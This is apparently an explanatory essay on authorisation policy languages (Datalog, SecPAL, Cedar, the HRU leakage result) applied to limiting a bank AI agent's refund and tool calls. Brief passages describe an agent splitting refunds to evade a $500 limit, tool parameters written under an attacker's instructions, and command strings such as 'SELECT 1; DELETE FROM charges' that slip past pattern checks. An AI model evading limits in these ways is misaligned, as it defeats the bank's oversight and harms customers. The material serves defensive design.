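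Appel and Felten chose a *higher-order* logic, which can quantify over predicates as well as over things. This lets users define notions such as "controls" inside the logic and prove the rules for using them as lemmas. Alice can include those proofs with her request, so Bob has to trust only a small set of basic rules. She could also combine theorems based on two authentication systems' definitions, and a server that had seen neither set of definitions could check the result.

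Finding a proof can be easier for the requester than for the server. Garg (2007), in *An Introduction to Proof-Carrying Authorization*, gives the example of a file that someone may read because they are the root user, because they own it, or because the owner has allowed them to. The server would have to try each possibility in turn, but the requester usually knows which one applies. The server can then check the proof in time proportional to its length. Requesters can also search within a decidable part of the logic, as Appel and Felten suggest, and need not tell the server which part they chose. Bauer, Schneider and Felten implemented proof-carrying authorisation for the web as modules for a standard web server, with parts of the policy spread across different machines.

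When the requester has to supply the proof, the server can always determine whether that proof is valid, but it doesn't determine whether a proof exists. It will therefore refuse a requester who is entitled to access but can't find the proof. The server also has to disclose the relevant parts of its policy, because the requester needs them to construct a proof. For the bank's agent, the harness or even the language model could supply the proof, because a mistaken proof leads only to a refusal. But an agent that reasons badly may then fail to make refunds that the bank wants it to make.

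### Running Datalog rules until nothing changes

To find the answer itself, the gateway needs a weaker language. *Datalog* is a rule language that handles chains of delegation and always produces an answer. A Datalog program consists of facts and of rules with variables, where "P ← Q, R" means P holds if Q and R both hold.

Suppose that Maria is a supervisor who has delegated approvals to Omar. Omar has delegated them to Lena, and Lena has delegated them back to Maria. Lena has approved a refund of $40 on charge 7731. The facts are:

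- supervisor(maria)
- delegates(maria, omar), delegates(omar, lena), delegates(lena, maria)
- approves(lena, 7731, 40)

The bank has three rules:

1. may_approve(X) ← supervisor(X)
2. may_approve(Y) ← may_approve(X), delegates(X, Y)
3. may_refund(C, A) ← may_approve(X), approves(X, C, A)

In each round, the engine applies every rule to all the facts it had at the start of the round and adds the conclusions:

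| Round | New facts | From rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | may_approve(maria) | 1 |
| 2 | may_approve(omar) | 2 |
| 3 | may_approve(lena) | 2 |
| 4 | may_refund(7731, 40) | 3 |
| 5 | none | |

In round 4 the engine also derives may_approve(maria) from Lena's delegation, but it already has that fact, so the circular delegation causes no problem. The engine stops after round 5. The resulting set, called the *least fixed point*, contains exactly the facts that follow from the program. It includes may_refund(7731, 40) but not may_refund(7731, 400), so the gateway permits a $40 refund on charge 7731 and refuses a $400 refund.

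The process has to halt because the rules never create new names or numbers. This program contains five constants (three people, a charge and an amount), so there are at most 5 possible facts of the form may_approve(X) and 25 of the form may_refund(C, A). Every round except the last adds at least one of these 30 facts, so there are at most 31 rounds.

The same counting bounds the running time. With n constants there are at most n + n² derived facts, and since rule 3 has three variables, the engine has to try at most n³ ways of filling it in per round. These bounds are polynomial in n, but the exponents depend on the rules, and a rule with twenty variables could require n²⁰ attempts. The usual claim that Datalog is polynomial in the data therefore takes the rules as fixed. Becker, Fournet and Gordon, in *Design and Semantics of a Decentralized Authorization Language*, justify measuring complexity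 this way by observing that plain facts typically outnumber rules by several orders of magnitude.

Some small additions to the language destroy these guarantees:

- *Function symbols.* The rule may_approve(deputy(X)) ← may_approve(X) makes Maria's deputy an approver, then her deputy's deputy, and so on without end.
- *Unrestricted arithmetic.* The rule may_refund(C, A + 1) ← may_refund(C, A) produces a new amount in every round. Comparisons can also cause trouble if the engine has to reason about amounts whose values it doesn't know. Becker and colleagues warn that kinds of constraint which are easy on their own can become undecidable when a language mixes them.
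- *Careless negation.* Suppose one rule makes Lena trusted if she is not suspended, and another makes her suspended if she is not trusted. Then "trusted and not suspended" fits the rules, but so does "suspended and not trusted", and nothing in the program determines whether her approval counts.

### SecPAL

SecPAL, the language that Becker and colleagues designed at Microsoft Research, adds delegation and constraints to this foundation while keeping the guarantees. Its statements, called assertions, have the form

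A says fact if fact₁, …, factₙ, c

where A is the issuer and c is a constraint, such as a comparison of two numbers. The bank could delegate small refunds to Maria with the first of these assertions, and she could use that authority with the second:

1. Bank says Maria can say₀ Agent can refund a on c if a ≤ 500
2. Maria says Agent can refund 40 on 7731

Three deduction rules define the meaning of the language. The first is that a principal says a fact if it has issued an assertion for that fact, and the assertion's conditions and constraint hold once constants replace the variables. The *can say* rule is that if A says B can say a fact, and B says it, then A says it too. The *can act as* rule covers roles. If A says B can act as C, then everything A says about C also applies to B.

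For the $40 refund, the engine sets a to 40 and c to 7731 in assertion 1. Since 40 ≤ 500, the bank says that Maria can say that the agent can refund 40 on 7731. Maria does say this, so the bank says it too. If she had signed an approval for $600, the constraint would have failed and her statement would have had no effect at the bank.

The subscript controls further delegation. With *can say₀*, the engine must establish Maria's statement without using the *can say* rule again, so Omar's approval of the refund doesn't count if she only delegated the decision to him. With *can say∞*, she may pass her authority on, and Omar may do the same. Nesting *can say₀* allows delegation to any fixed depth. For example, "Alice says Bob can say₀ x can say₀ y is a friend" lets Bob appoint others who can't appoint anyone further.

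Becker and colleagues show that some earlier languages failed to enforce such limits. Suppose Charlie may say who is a friend but may not delegate this. He gets around the restriction by declaring that anyone who "is a friend2" is a friend, then letting Doris say who "is a friend2". SecPAL prevents this by applying the restriction to every condition in that branch of the proof. A statement accepted under *can say₀* therefore depends only on assertions issued by the named principal.

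#### Keeping constraints easy

Other languages kept evaluation manageable by restricting the available constraints, in some cases to constraints on a single variable. Becker and colleagues noticed that in practice the variables already have values by the time anyone needs to check a constraint. So they allow numerical comparisons, file paths, text patterns and any further constraint that a computer can check in polynomial time once the values are known. An assertion is *safe*, which is their term for well-formed, if it meets three conditions:

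- None of its conditional facts contains *can say*.
- Every variable in the constraint also occurs elsewhere in the assertion.
- If the main fact doesn't contain *can say*, each of its variables occurs in a conditional fact.

The third condition rules out an obvious way to write the bank's limit, "Bank says Agent can refund a on c if a ≤ 500". Nothing in this assertion supplies a charge or an amount, so it would grant refunds on every conceivable charge. The bank can repair it by adding a condition:

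Bank says Agent can refund a on c if Agent requests a on c, a ≤ 500

When a tool call arrives, the gateway adds "Bank says Agent requests 40 on 7731" to the facts, which gives both variables their values. Assertion 1 above doesn't need the extra condition because Maria's statement supplies the values.

#### Translation into Datalog with constraints

To evaluate a request, SecPAL translates the assertions into Datalog rules that may also contain constraints. The issuer and the delegation depth become arguments of the predicates. Assertion 1 turns into two rules, which read as follows if we keep SecPAL's notation and write k for either depth:

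- Bank saysₖ Maria can say₀ Agent can refund a on c ← a ≤ 500
- Bank says∞ Agent can refund a on c ← x says₀ Agent can refund a on c, Bank says∞ x can say₀ Agent can refund a on c

The order of the conditions in the second rule matters. The engine first looks for someone who has said that the agent can make the refund, and finds Maria's statement with the values 40 and 7731. Only then does it check whether the bank lets her say this, so the constraint it reaches is 40 ≤ 500 and not a ≤ 500. (The translation also adds rules for *can act as*, which don't affect this example.)

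Computing every consequence in advance, as in the rounds above, would be wasteful because each request may arrive with different signed assertions. SecPAL's engine instead works backwards from the question. The standard way of doing this, used in the programming language Prolog, can loop forever even on simple policies. SecPAL avoids this by keeping a table of the subquestions it has already seen. If one comes up again, the engine waits for answers to the earlier copy rather than starting over.

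Negation appears only in the final question that the gateway puts to the policy, never in an assertion. The absence of a fact therefore can't be used to derive another fact, and the circle around Lena's suspension can't arise. In one of Becker and colleagues' examples, a manager may initiate a payment if nobody has initiated it already. They proved that if the assertions are safe and the questions similarly safe, evaluation always ends with the correct answers, in time polynomial in the number of unconditional assertions and the length of the constants.

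SecPAL belongs to a family of related languages. Binder is close to plain Datalog, but its predicates can carry the name of the principal who asserted them. Delegation Logic also builds on Datalog and lets a policy set a numeric limit on the depth of a delegation, although Charlie's trick defeats this limit. DKAL, by Yuri Gurevich and Itay Neeman, came after SecPAL and adds messages addressed to particular principals, who can quote them to others.

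### Parameters have values when the request arrives

A refund tool can't run until the agent's call contains an actual amount, so the policy engine never has to solve for it. *SecPAL* (Becker, Fournet and Gordon, 2006) defines x ≤ y to hold when both values are integers and the first is no greater than the second. Checking a $40 refund against a $500 limit takes one such comparison. Checking the charge number, the account or the time of day is no harder. Evaluating a request is therefore not an obstacle to governing an agent's actions by their parameters.

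The engine can also use values that aren't in the call, as long as it can look them up or compute them quickly. SecPAL does this with a function that returns the current time, and a bank could add one that returns an account's balance. Becker and colleagues require such a function to return the same value throughout while the engine evaluates a request, since the engine may use it more than once.

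Policy writers still have to guard against amounts that aren't numbers. Under the definition above, "a ≤ 500" is false if the agent sends the text "forty thousand" as the amount, so the refund doesn't go through. But "not (501 ≤ a)", which looks equivalent, is true for the same text, because the comparison inside the brackets is false. The full SecPAL language has types that should catch this before evaluation. A gateway that accepts loosely structured output from a language model needs a similar check, or at least limits written in the first form, which is false when the amount isn't a number.

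## Analysing a whole policy, and why some questions have no algorithm

When the agent proposes a refund, the gateway has every value it needs to decide. The bank's compliance team has a harder job, because it cares about requests nobody has made yet and permissions someone may change later. The leakage question is whether permitted changes could give someone a right they shouldn't have, and no algorithm can answer it in its general form.

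### Commands that change the matrix

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved this in *Protection in Operating Systems*, using a version of the access matrix with explicit rules for changing it. In their model, a protection system has a finite set of rights, such as "read" and "own", and a finite set of *commands*. A command tests whether particular cells contain particular rights and, if they all do, carries out a fixed list of operations. The six possible operations are entering a right into a cell, deleting a right from a cell, creating or destroying a subject (a principal with its own row), and creating or destroying an object. Commands have no loops or branches, and they can't test whether a right is absent.

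This command lets the owner of a file give someone else permission to read it:

```
command CONFER_read(owner, friend, file)
  if own in (owner, file)
  then enter read into (friend, file)
end
```

A command *leaks* a right if it enters the right into a cell that didn't contain it. A starting matrix is safe for that right if no sequence of commands can leak it. By this definition, an owner who lets a colleague read a file has leaked "read", which is usually harmless. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest first deleting from the matrix the subjects we trust not to pass the right on. The bank could delete Maria and the other supervisors, then check whether the agent and the customers could still enter "approve" anywhere new.

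### A computer inside an access matrix

The proof uses Turing machines, a simple mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells with one symbol in each, a head over one cell, and a finite number of states. At each step, the current state and the symbol under the head determine which symbol the machine writes, which way the head moves, and which state comes next. These machines can carry out any computation an ordinary program can. No algorithm can determine, for every Turing machine, whether it ever reaches its final state.

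An access matrix can imitate any of these machines. Each tape cell becomes a subject, and each subject owns the one for the next cell, which keeps them in order. Symbols and states become rights that subjects hold over themselves. For example, suppose the tape contains W, X and Y, and the machine is in state q with its head over the X. The matrix looks like this, with "end" marking the last cell used so far:

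| | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | W | own | |
| s₂ | | X, q | own |
| s₃ | | | Y, end |

Suppose that a machine in state q that reads X must write Z, move left and switch to state p. The corresponding command takes two subjects, s and s′. It tests that s owns s′ and that s′ holds both q and X over itself. It then deletes q and X from that cell, enters Z in their place, and enters p into the cell where s meets itself. Running it on s₁ and s₂ gives:

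| | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | W, p | own | |
| s₂ | | Z | own |
| s₃ | | | Y, end |

Rightward moves work in much the same way. If the head passes the end of the tape, a command creates a new subject, makes the old last subject its owner and moves the "end" mark along. The matrix always contains exactly one state, so at most one command can apply at a time, and the matrix follows the machine step by step. The access right that stands for the final state leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state. An algorithm for the leakage question could therefore also determine, for every Turing machine, whether it reaches its final state, and no algorithm can do that.

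The commands only test, enter and delete rights and create subjects. Real systems do all of these, although nobody would design permissions like this on purpose. Writing a separate algorithm for each system would not always work either, because Harrison and colleagues show that for one fixed set of commands, no algorithm gives the right answer on every starting matrix.

Real computers have limited memory, so they can't keep creating subjects forever. If no command can create anything, the question becomes decidable. It is still as hard as any problem solvable in polynomial memory, and the known methods for such problems can take exponential time.

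### Systems for which the question has an answer

The theorem leaves open whether an algorithm exists for a useful class of systems. Harrison and colleagues compare this to the grammars of programming languages. No algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous, but most programming languages use a kind of grammar that a known test can show to be unambiguous.

They found such a class in *mono-operational* systems, where every command performs a single operation. A command in these systems can't create a subject and also give it rights, so it can't attach a new, labelled cell to the end of a tape. Newly created subjects are all alike, and a leak never needs more than one of them. This limits how long the shortest leak can be, so an algorithm can try every sequence of commands up to that length. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*,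 found and corrected a mistake in the original proof of how hard this problem is. The proof assumes that deletions make no difference in these systems, but they can, because deleting a right and then entering it again counts as a leak.

Harrison and colleagues acknowledge that mono-operational systems are too limited for most purposes. Even the command that creates a file and makes its creator the owner needs two operations.

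In a take-grant system, a subject with the "take" right over another can acquire the other's rights, and a subject with the "grant" right can pass its own rights on. According to the textbook chapter *Foundational Results*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder showed in 1976 that the question is decidable for their system in time proportional to the system's size. The rules for taking and granting are the same in every such system, so a designer can't write special commands that imitate a Turing machine.

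Lecture notes from Purdue University list the question as still undecidable in the monotonic case, where rights can be added but never deleted.

### Changing the question

Whether leakage is decidable depends on the model and on how we state the property. *On the Decidability of the Safety Problem for Access Control Policies* (2006) argues that earlier attempts to restrict the model had produced systems too weak for practical use. It instead restates the property in a new logic that can express many kinds of safety requirement, and proves that an algorithm can check the requirements in a useful part of that logic.

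Li, Mitchell and Winsborough studied role-based trust policies, in which principals issue statements about who belongs to which role. They asked what could happen if some principals changed their statements. Kolovski reports in the survey *Logic-Based Access Control Policy Specification and Management* that such work identified a class of models and questions for which leakage is decidable and efficient algorithms exist. The main limitation is that each state of the system must be described in positive Datalog (Datalog without negation).

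Positive rules make a policy easier to analyse because an extra fact can add conclusions but never remove them. In the simplest case, an analyst can find the worst that untrusted principals could do by adding every statement they could make and running the rules once.

The delegation rules from the earlier Datalog example show how this works. Maria is a supervisor, she has delegated approvals to Omar, and anyone who may approve may also delegate. Suppose the bank controls the list of supervisors and trusts Maria not to delegate to anyone else, but Omar can delegate to whomever he likes. The worst case then includes delegates(omar, agent), and may_approve(agent) follows, so the agent could become an approver. The bank could prevent this by accepting delegations only from supervisors:

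may_approve(Y) ← supervisor(X), delegates(X, Y)

Now the worst case gives approval rights only to Maria and Omar. The analyst doesn't have to consider the order in which people issue statements, because the worst case already includes all the statements.

### Cedar's rules

Even if nobody can change a policy, there may be no algorithm for comparing it with another. A Datalog engine can decide any single request, but no algorithm can always determine whether two Datalog programs are equivalent, as Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Cedar*. If the bank's compliance team tidies up a set of recursive delegation rules, it can't rely on a program to confirm that the new rules permit the same requests as the old ones. Cutler and colleagues designed Cedar so that an algorithm can always answer questions like this.

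A Cedar policy has an effect, which is either *permit* or *forbid*, then a scope that limits the principal, action and resource, and then optional conditions. If the bank treats the customer's account as the resource, it could write:

```
permit (
  principal in Group::"service-agents",
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource
)
when { context.amount <= 500 };

forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
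  resource
)
when { resource.frozen };
```

The engine allows a request if at least one permit applies and no forbid does. A service agent can therefore refund $40 to an ordinary account but not to a frozen one, where a forbid applies. The engine denies a $600 refund because no permit covers it. The order of the policies doesn't affect the result.

Principals, resources and actions are all *entities*. An entity can have attributes, such as "frozen", and can belong to groups that belong to larger groups. The operator "in" follows these memberships through any number of levels. But unlike in Datalog, the conclusion of one policy can't serve as a condition in another, so the bank would have to represent Omar's delegated authority as a group membership or an attribute. Cedar also relies on a single central collection of policies and has no *says* operator for combining statements from different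 issuers. Cutler and colleagues mention decentralised authorisation as a possible extension.

Cedar has no loops and no state. A condition can test whether a set contains a value, but it can't apply a test to each member or keep a record of earlier requests. Evaluation therefore always finishes, usually in time proportional to the size of the policies, although some set operations can make it quadratic.

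A policy's author can check it with Cedar's *validator* before using it. The validator requires a *schema*, which lists the types of entity, their attributes, and the kinds of principal, resource and context that each action accepts. It checks the policy for every combination of types that the schema allows. The policy must test that an optional attribute is present before using it.

Validation matters for security because Cedar ignores any policy that causes an error during evaluation, as Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024) explain in *How We Built Cedar*. Suppose someone at the bank mistypes "resource.frozen" as "resource.frozn" in the forbid policy. The validator would reject the policy. Without validation, Cedar would ignore the policy on every request, and the agent could refund money to frozen accounts.

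The validator doesn't rule out arithmetic overflow, though. Cedar's integers have 64 bits, so the largest is 9,223,372,036,854,775,807. Suppose the bank permits all refunds and separately forbids any for which context.amount + context.fee > 500. If the agent asks for the largest possible amount with a fee of 1, the addition overflows, Cedar ignores the forbid, and the refund goes through. If the bank instead puts the limit in the permit, the same error makes Cedar ignore the permit and refuse the request. Limits on amounts are therefore safer in permits than in forbids.

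### How fast Cedar is

Cutler and colleagues compared Cedar with two other open-source languages. OpenFGA decides requests from relationships between users and resources, and Rego builds on Datalog. They wrote policies in all three languages for document sharing based on Google Drive, code hosting based on GitHub, and a to-do list application called TinyTodo. For each amount of data, they generated 200 random datasets and 500 requests per dataset, and checked that all three engines gave the same answers. They timed only the decision, with all policies and data already in memory.

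| Application | Cedar's speed relative to OpenFGA | Cedar's speed relative to Rego |
|---|---|---|
| Document sharing | 28.7 times as fast | 60.4 times as fast |
| Code hosting | 34.4 times as fast | 80.8 times as fast |
| To-do lists | 35.2 times as fast | 42.8 times as fast |

These ratios use median times, averaged over the different amounts of data. In the document-sharing test, Cedar's median rose from 4 to 5 microseconds as the numbers of users, groups, documents and folders each rose from 5 to 50. OpenFGA's median rose from 89 to 219 microseconds and Rego's from 76 to 676.

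Most of the people who ran the comparison worked at AWS, which developed Cedar, and the tests suited Cedar in some ways. OpenFGA's developers told them that its in-memory store is mainly for debugging and isn't optimised. All three applications involve chains of membership, which Cedar and OpenFGA follow with built-in operations, but a Rego policy has to search for them. Rego scales much better if the application works out the memberships beforehand.

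These differences matter for a service that handles a huge number of requests, but probably not for the bank's agent. Even with 50 of each in the document-sharing test, OpenFGA finished 99 per cent of decisions within about 3 milliseconds and Rego within about 2, which is negligible next to the time a language model needs to write a tool call. The stronger reason to use Cedar for agents is that people can analyse its policies.

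### Turning policies into formulas

Cedar's analysis tools rely on an *SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver*, a program that tests whether a set of constraints can all hold at once and, if they can, supplies values that satisfy them. The theories cover things like numbers, strings and sets.

A *symbolic compiler* translates Cedar policies into such constraints, with variables in place of the details of a request. Let a be the refund amount, G the statement that the principal is a service agent, and F the statement that the account is frozen. The bank's two policies together permit a refund exactly when

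G ∧ (a ≤ 500) ∧ ¬F

where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". To find out whether the bank would ever permit a $40,000 refund, we add the constraint a = 40,000. Since a can't also be at most 500, the solver reports that the constraints are unsatisfiable, and the answer is no.

To compare two policy sets P and Q, the analysis asks for a request that one permits and the other doesn't:

(P ∧ ¬Q) ∨ (¬P ∧ Q)

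where ∨ means "or". If the solver finds no solution, the two sets are equivalent. If it finds one, the analysis turns the solution into a concrete example of a request and the surrounding data on which they disagree.

Group memberships and attributes are also unknowns in these formulas, so an answer covers all the data that the schema allows as well as all requests. This settles part of the leakage question. If the policies refuse a $40,000 refund whatever the group memberships are, nobody can obtain one through any sequence of membership changes. But the analysis doesn't cover which memberships people could bring about. The bank can use it to check what the policies would allow if the agent joined the supervisors' group, but not whether the agent could ever join.

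Cutler and colleagues wanted their translation to have three properties:

- It is *sound*, so if the analysis finds no difference between two policy sets, there isn't one.
- It is *complete*, so any difference it finds is real and there are no false alarms.
- It is *decidable*, so an algorithm can always solve the resulting constraints.

Groups made this analysis difficult. Cedar doesn't allow circular membership, so team A can't be in team B while team B is in team A. A solver without this rule would treat that case as possible and report a false alarm. Cutler and colleagues add constraints that rule out circular membership only for the entities a given policy can refer to, which are finite in number, and this is enough. Constraints about every group would make the problem undecidable and could leave the solver running until it times out.

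The translation also represents integers with 64 bits and tracks errors, so it would find the enormous refund in the overflow example. Someone testing the policy with ordinary amounts would probably miss it.

### What the developers proved

Cedar's developers modelled the language in Lean and used its proof checker to verify properties of the model. Disselkoen and colleagues report proofs that a forbid always overrides a permit, that the engine denies any request no permit covers, that the order of policies doesn't affect the decision, and that evaluation always ends. They also proved that a policy the validator accepts never causes a type error. According to AWS, that last proof ran to 4,686 lines and took 18 person-days.

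The engine that customers use is a separate program written in Rust. The developers test it against the Lean model on millions of random policies and requests, which gives good evidence that the two agree but doesn't prove it. Work on the proofs revealed four bugs, all in the validator, and random testing revealed 21 more in various parts of Cedar.

In 2024 the developers had proved only on paper that the translation into constraints was sound and complete. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) gives proofs in Lean, which also cover the step that turns a solver's solution back into a concrete example. The proofs cover five analyses: whether a policy set denies everything, whether it allows everything, whether one set allows everything that another does, whether two sets are equivalent, and whether two sets have no permitted requests in common.

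The proofs assume that the SMT solver is correct and that every entity mentioned in the policies or the data exists in the data. Missing entities could cause errors that violate nearly any interesting property, so the guarantee does not cover an operator who supplies incomplete data at run time.

Torlak ran a demonstration tool on eight sets of example policies. In each set, the median question took less than 20 milliseconds to translate and less than 40 to solve. The tool found possible mistakes, such as redundant policies, in three of the eight sets. AWS runs a Rust version of these analyses in production and tests it daily against the Lean version.

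### Two mistakes in refund and discount rules

Two examples from AWS show how these analyses work on the parameters of tool calls. In the first, one policy permits refunds for gold customers if the amount is less than $100. Another forbids refunds for gold and platinum customers if the amount is less than $500. Each policy looks reasonable on its own, and both would pass the validator.

If t is the customer's tier and a is the amount, the two policies together permit a refund when

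(t = Gold) ∧ (a < 100) ∧ ¬((t = Gold ∨ t = Platinum) ∧ (a < 500))

If t is Gold, the last part requires a to be at least 500, but the second part requires it to be less than 100. No amount satisfies both, so the forbid cancels the permit and gold customers get no refunds. The analysis can show that the permit never has any effect, but it can't determine what the author intended, which was perhaps to forbid refunds of *more* than $500.

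The second example is an edit to a discount rule. The original permits a bulk discount on orders of at least 50 units, unless the order includes a limited-edition product. Someone changes the exception so that it applies only if the order also has more than 200 units. The extra condition narrows the exception, so the edited rule permits more discounts than the original.

Let n be the number of units and L the statement that the order includes a limited-edition product. The rules are:

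- Old: (n ≥ 50) ∧ ¬L
- New: (n ≥ 50) ∧ ¬(L ∧ (n > 200))

The new rule permits an order that the old one refused only when L is true and n is between 50 and 200. AWS gives the example of 73 limited-edition units. The new rule refuses no order that the old one permitted, because its exception covers only orders that the old exception already covered. The analysis therefore reports that the new rule is more permissive for discounts. It also reports that the refund rule in the same policy set hasn't changed.

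Sample tests could easily have missed this. Both versions of the rule refuse limited-edition orders of 30 and 250 units, for example, so testing only those quantities would show no difference. The analysis covers every quantity at once, but someone still has to decide whether the bank or shop wanted the extra discounts.

### What analysis costs

Each gain in what a language can express may cost the ability to analyse it. The same two questions have quite different answers in different languages:

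| Language | Does this policy permit this request? | Do two policies permit the same requests? |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Decidable, usually in linear time | Decidable |
| Datalog | Decidable, in polynomial time for fixed rules | Undecidable |
| Unrestricted first-order logic | Undecidable | Undecidable |

Cedar omits the recursive rules that let Datalog follow chains of delegation, so its users can check that a rewritten policy hasn't changed what the agent may do. If the bank needs complicated delegation more than such checks, Datalog may be the better choice.

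Adding features doesn't always cause this loss. Cedar's developers later added dates and times, which are useful for rules like "no refunds more than 90 days after the order", without losing soundness, completeness or decidability. Extending the proofs took eight days. An incomplete analysis can also be useful. Torlak describes Zelkova, an AWS tool for an older policy language, as sound but not complete, and AWS uses it about a billion times a day.

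Keeping a policy language simple may also move the difficult part into code that the analysis doesn't cover. Suppose the bank wants to permit a refund only if every item in it costs less than $50. Cedar can't loop over the items, but the gateway could work out the highest price and put it in the context for Cedar to check. The analysis would then cover every value that price could take, but it wouldn't catch mistakes in the code that calculates it. A daily limit on refunds has the same problem. Cedar can compare a running total with the limit, but its analysis treats the total as an arbitrary number and can't show that the gateway adds each refund to it.

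## Access to a resource and a proposed operation with parameters

When Cedar's analysis compares two refund policies, it treats the refund amount as one more unknown, like the customer's tier. This suggests a language built for access control can govern operations without any changes. But Brooker, an AWS engineer who works on agent safety, writes in *Agent Safety is a Box* that most of today's authorisation systems cannot express some of the constraints people want on agents' actions. Both views have some merit, because policies in a language may be able to refer to a parameter even if the language has no useful test to apply to it.

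### Access rules and action rules

Write a request as (p, a, r, v, e). Here p is the principal, a is the type of action, r is the resource, v is the list of parameter values for this particular operation, and e is the rest of the context, such as the time. A policy F maps each request to permit or deny. It is an *access rule* if the parameters never make a difference:

F(p, a, r, v, e) = F(p, a, r, v′, e) for all v and v′

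A rule is an *action rule* if changing only the operation's parameters can change the decision. "Service agents may issue refunds of up to $500" is an action rule because the decision depends on the amount, whereas "service agents may issue refunds" is an access rule.

Whether a rule is an action rule depends partly on how the designer divides the call between r and v. A program that opens a file passes the file's path to the operating system as a parameter, yet access control has traditionally treated the file as the resource. If a designer instead declared a single resource called "the file system" and left the path among the parameters, "Tom may read ledger.txt" would become an action rule. The operation of reading a file doesn't determine which description is correct.

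### Is there a difference in kind?

This suggests an argument that governing operations is just access control under another name:

1. A proposed operation is a request.
2. Its parameters are attributes of that request.
3. Policy languages can test the attributes of requests.

Each premise is mostly true, and the exceptions cause most of the trouble with agents.

A single tool call can contain several operations. A shell command can copy a file, send it to another machine and delete the original, and the engine has to permit or deny the whole request. Several calls can also add up to one operation, as when an agent makes three refunds of $400 to get around a limit of $500.

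Calling parameters "attributes" obscures who supplies them. Someone other than the requester normally maintains an attribute such as "this account is frozen", but the language model writes the parameters of a tool call, and it may be following an attacker's instructions. This matters less for the amount in issue_refund, because the amount is an instruction and cannot be false. If the gateway checks the value 40 and passes that same value on, the tool pays $40. Requesters have always chosen the resource too, such as the file Tom asks for, without this causing concern. But the reason "Defective product" is a claim about the world and may be false. A rule that permits refunds only for defective products therefore relies on the agent to say truthfully whether the product is defective.

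The last premise holds when the language has operators suited to the parameter's type. Such operators are easy to provide for numbers and short codes, but not for a paragraph of English or a shell script.

I don't think access to a resource and a proposed operation with parameters differ in kind. An access-control language can govern an operation well if the relevant parameters are instructions it can interpret, but it does badly if they are reports or if their meaning has to be worked out from text.

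### Three ways to write a $500 limit

The bank could create one right per amount, such as "refund exactly $40.00". This turns the limit into an access rule, but it needs a huge number of rights, like the access matrix with a column for every amount. The bank could instead offer two tools, one for small refunds and one for any refund, and give the agent access only to the first. This works with far fewer rights, but the check on the amount is now inside the small-refund tool, where policy analysis doesn't cover it.

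The amount could instead be a property of the resource. If the resource is the disputed charge, the condition is `resource.amount <= 500`, which tests the amount of the original charge and ignores the amount of the refund. The bank could fix this by creating a new resource for each proposed refund, with the amount attached. But that resource wouldn't exist until the agent made the request, and its attributes would just repeat the request's parameters.

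The remaining option is to put the amount in the context and test context.amount <= 500. This gives the limit the bank asked for, but not everything it probably wants:

| Encoding | $40 refund on a $600 charge | $5,000 refund on a $300 charge | $400 refund on a $40 charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| One right per amount | Permit | Deny | Permit |
| Amount of the charge, as a property of the resource | Deny | Permit | Permit |
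| Amount of the refund, in the context | Permit | Deny | Permit |
| Refund in the context, compared with both $500 and the charge | Permit | Deny | Deny |

The last row needs a parameter and a property of the resource in the same condition: `context.amount <= 500 && context.amount <= resource.amount`. Brooker's example of a good refund policy has this form. It limits a refund to the original purchase price and allows one refund per order. The sample Cedar policy in his post enforces neither limit, because it tests only the username and whether the amount is below 500. Limiting each order to one refund also requires a record of earlier calls.

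Even a plain numerical limit is easy to get slightly wrong. AWS gives an example whose stated requirement is "$500 or less" but whose policy tests amount < 500, so it refuses a refund of exactly $500. That mistake is harmless. It's more worrying that an upper limit alone permits a refund of −$40,000, which a carelessly written tool might carry out by taking money from the customer. The number 500 also means different things in dollars, cents and yen. A safer condition is:

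```
context.input.amount > 0 &&
context.input.amount <= 500 &&
context.input.currency == "USD"
```

### Lists, text, queries and commands

Suppose the agent can email case files, and every recipient must be one of the bank's two auditors. Cedar can check this with a single set operation:

```
["ana@bank.example", "raj@bank.example"].containsAll(context.input.to)
```

If the policy used containsAny here, the agent could send a file to an attacker by including one auditor on the list. The policy also has to cover every parameter that can hold an address, so a rule about "to" isn't enough if the tool also has a "bcc" field.

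If the bank instead wants every address to end in "@bank.example", Cedar can't express the rule, because it can't apply a pattern to each member of a set. *Add basic all? and any? operators* (2023) proposed adding this. Cedar's developers accepted the proposal in November 2023 and revised it to make it easier to analyse. But analysis is Cedar's main attraction, and they rejected the proposal in May 2024 after finding that even the revised version wasn't analysable.

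Free text is harder to check. Cedar has no regular expressions, only a "like" operator in which * stands for any text. A rule that forbids emails containing "account number" would miss "acct no." and would block "we will never ask for your account number". AWS's gateway can also send text to a classifier and use its score in a rule. Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* gives an example rule that forbids a call if the classifier's confidence that the prompt contains violence is above 0.2. The policy is guaranteed to block any text that scores above 0.2, but the classifier can be wrong, so violent text may still get through.

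A database query looks more promising because it has a formal grammar. Suppose the bank gives its agent a tool run_query(sql) and wants it only to read data. It might permit calls where

```
context.input.sql like "SELECT *"
```

This check accepts "SELECT name FROM customers", but it also accepts "SELECT 1; DELETE FROM charges", which deletes every charge if the database runs both statements. A regular expression would be more precise, but SQL allows queries to be nested to any depth, and regular expressions can't match unlimited nesting. The gateway could parse the query and put the statement type and table names in the context. Replacing run_query with a narrower tool, such as get_charge(charge_id), is often simpler. The bank could also let the agent connect through a database account that can only read certain tables, so that the database parses the query and enforces ordinary access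 control itself.

Shell commands have the same problem with patterns. A rule that permits "cat *", intended for displaying files, also permits "cat notes.txt; rm notes.txt", which displays a file and then deletes it. A parser can catch this example, but it helps little with "python report.py", whose effect depends on the contents of report.py. The script can perform any computation, and no algorithm can determine for every script whether it ever deletes a file. The policy can still permit a short list of exact commands and scripts that nobody else can edit. For other commands, it makes more sense to use a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and machines they can reach.

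### Older rules about operations

People wrote rules about operations long before AI agents existed. In 1987 David Clark and David Wilson compared military security, which was mostly about who could read secrets, with commercial security, which was more concerned with fraud and error. A company doesn't want its clerks to write whatever they like in the ledger, even if they have legitimate access to it. Clark and Wilson proposed the *well-formed transaction*, a procedure that changes data only in ways that keep it consistent, such as making two matching entries so that the books still balance. Someone certifies each procedure, and permissions specify which user may run which procedure on which data items.

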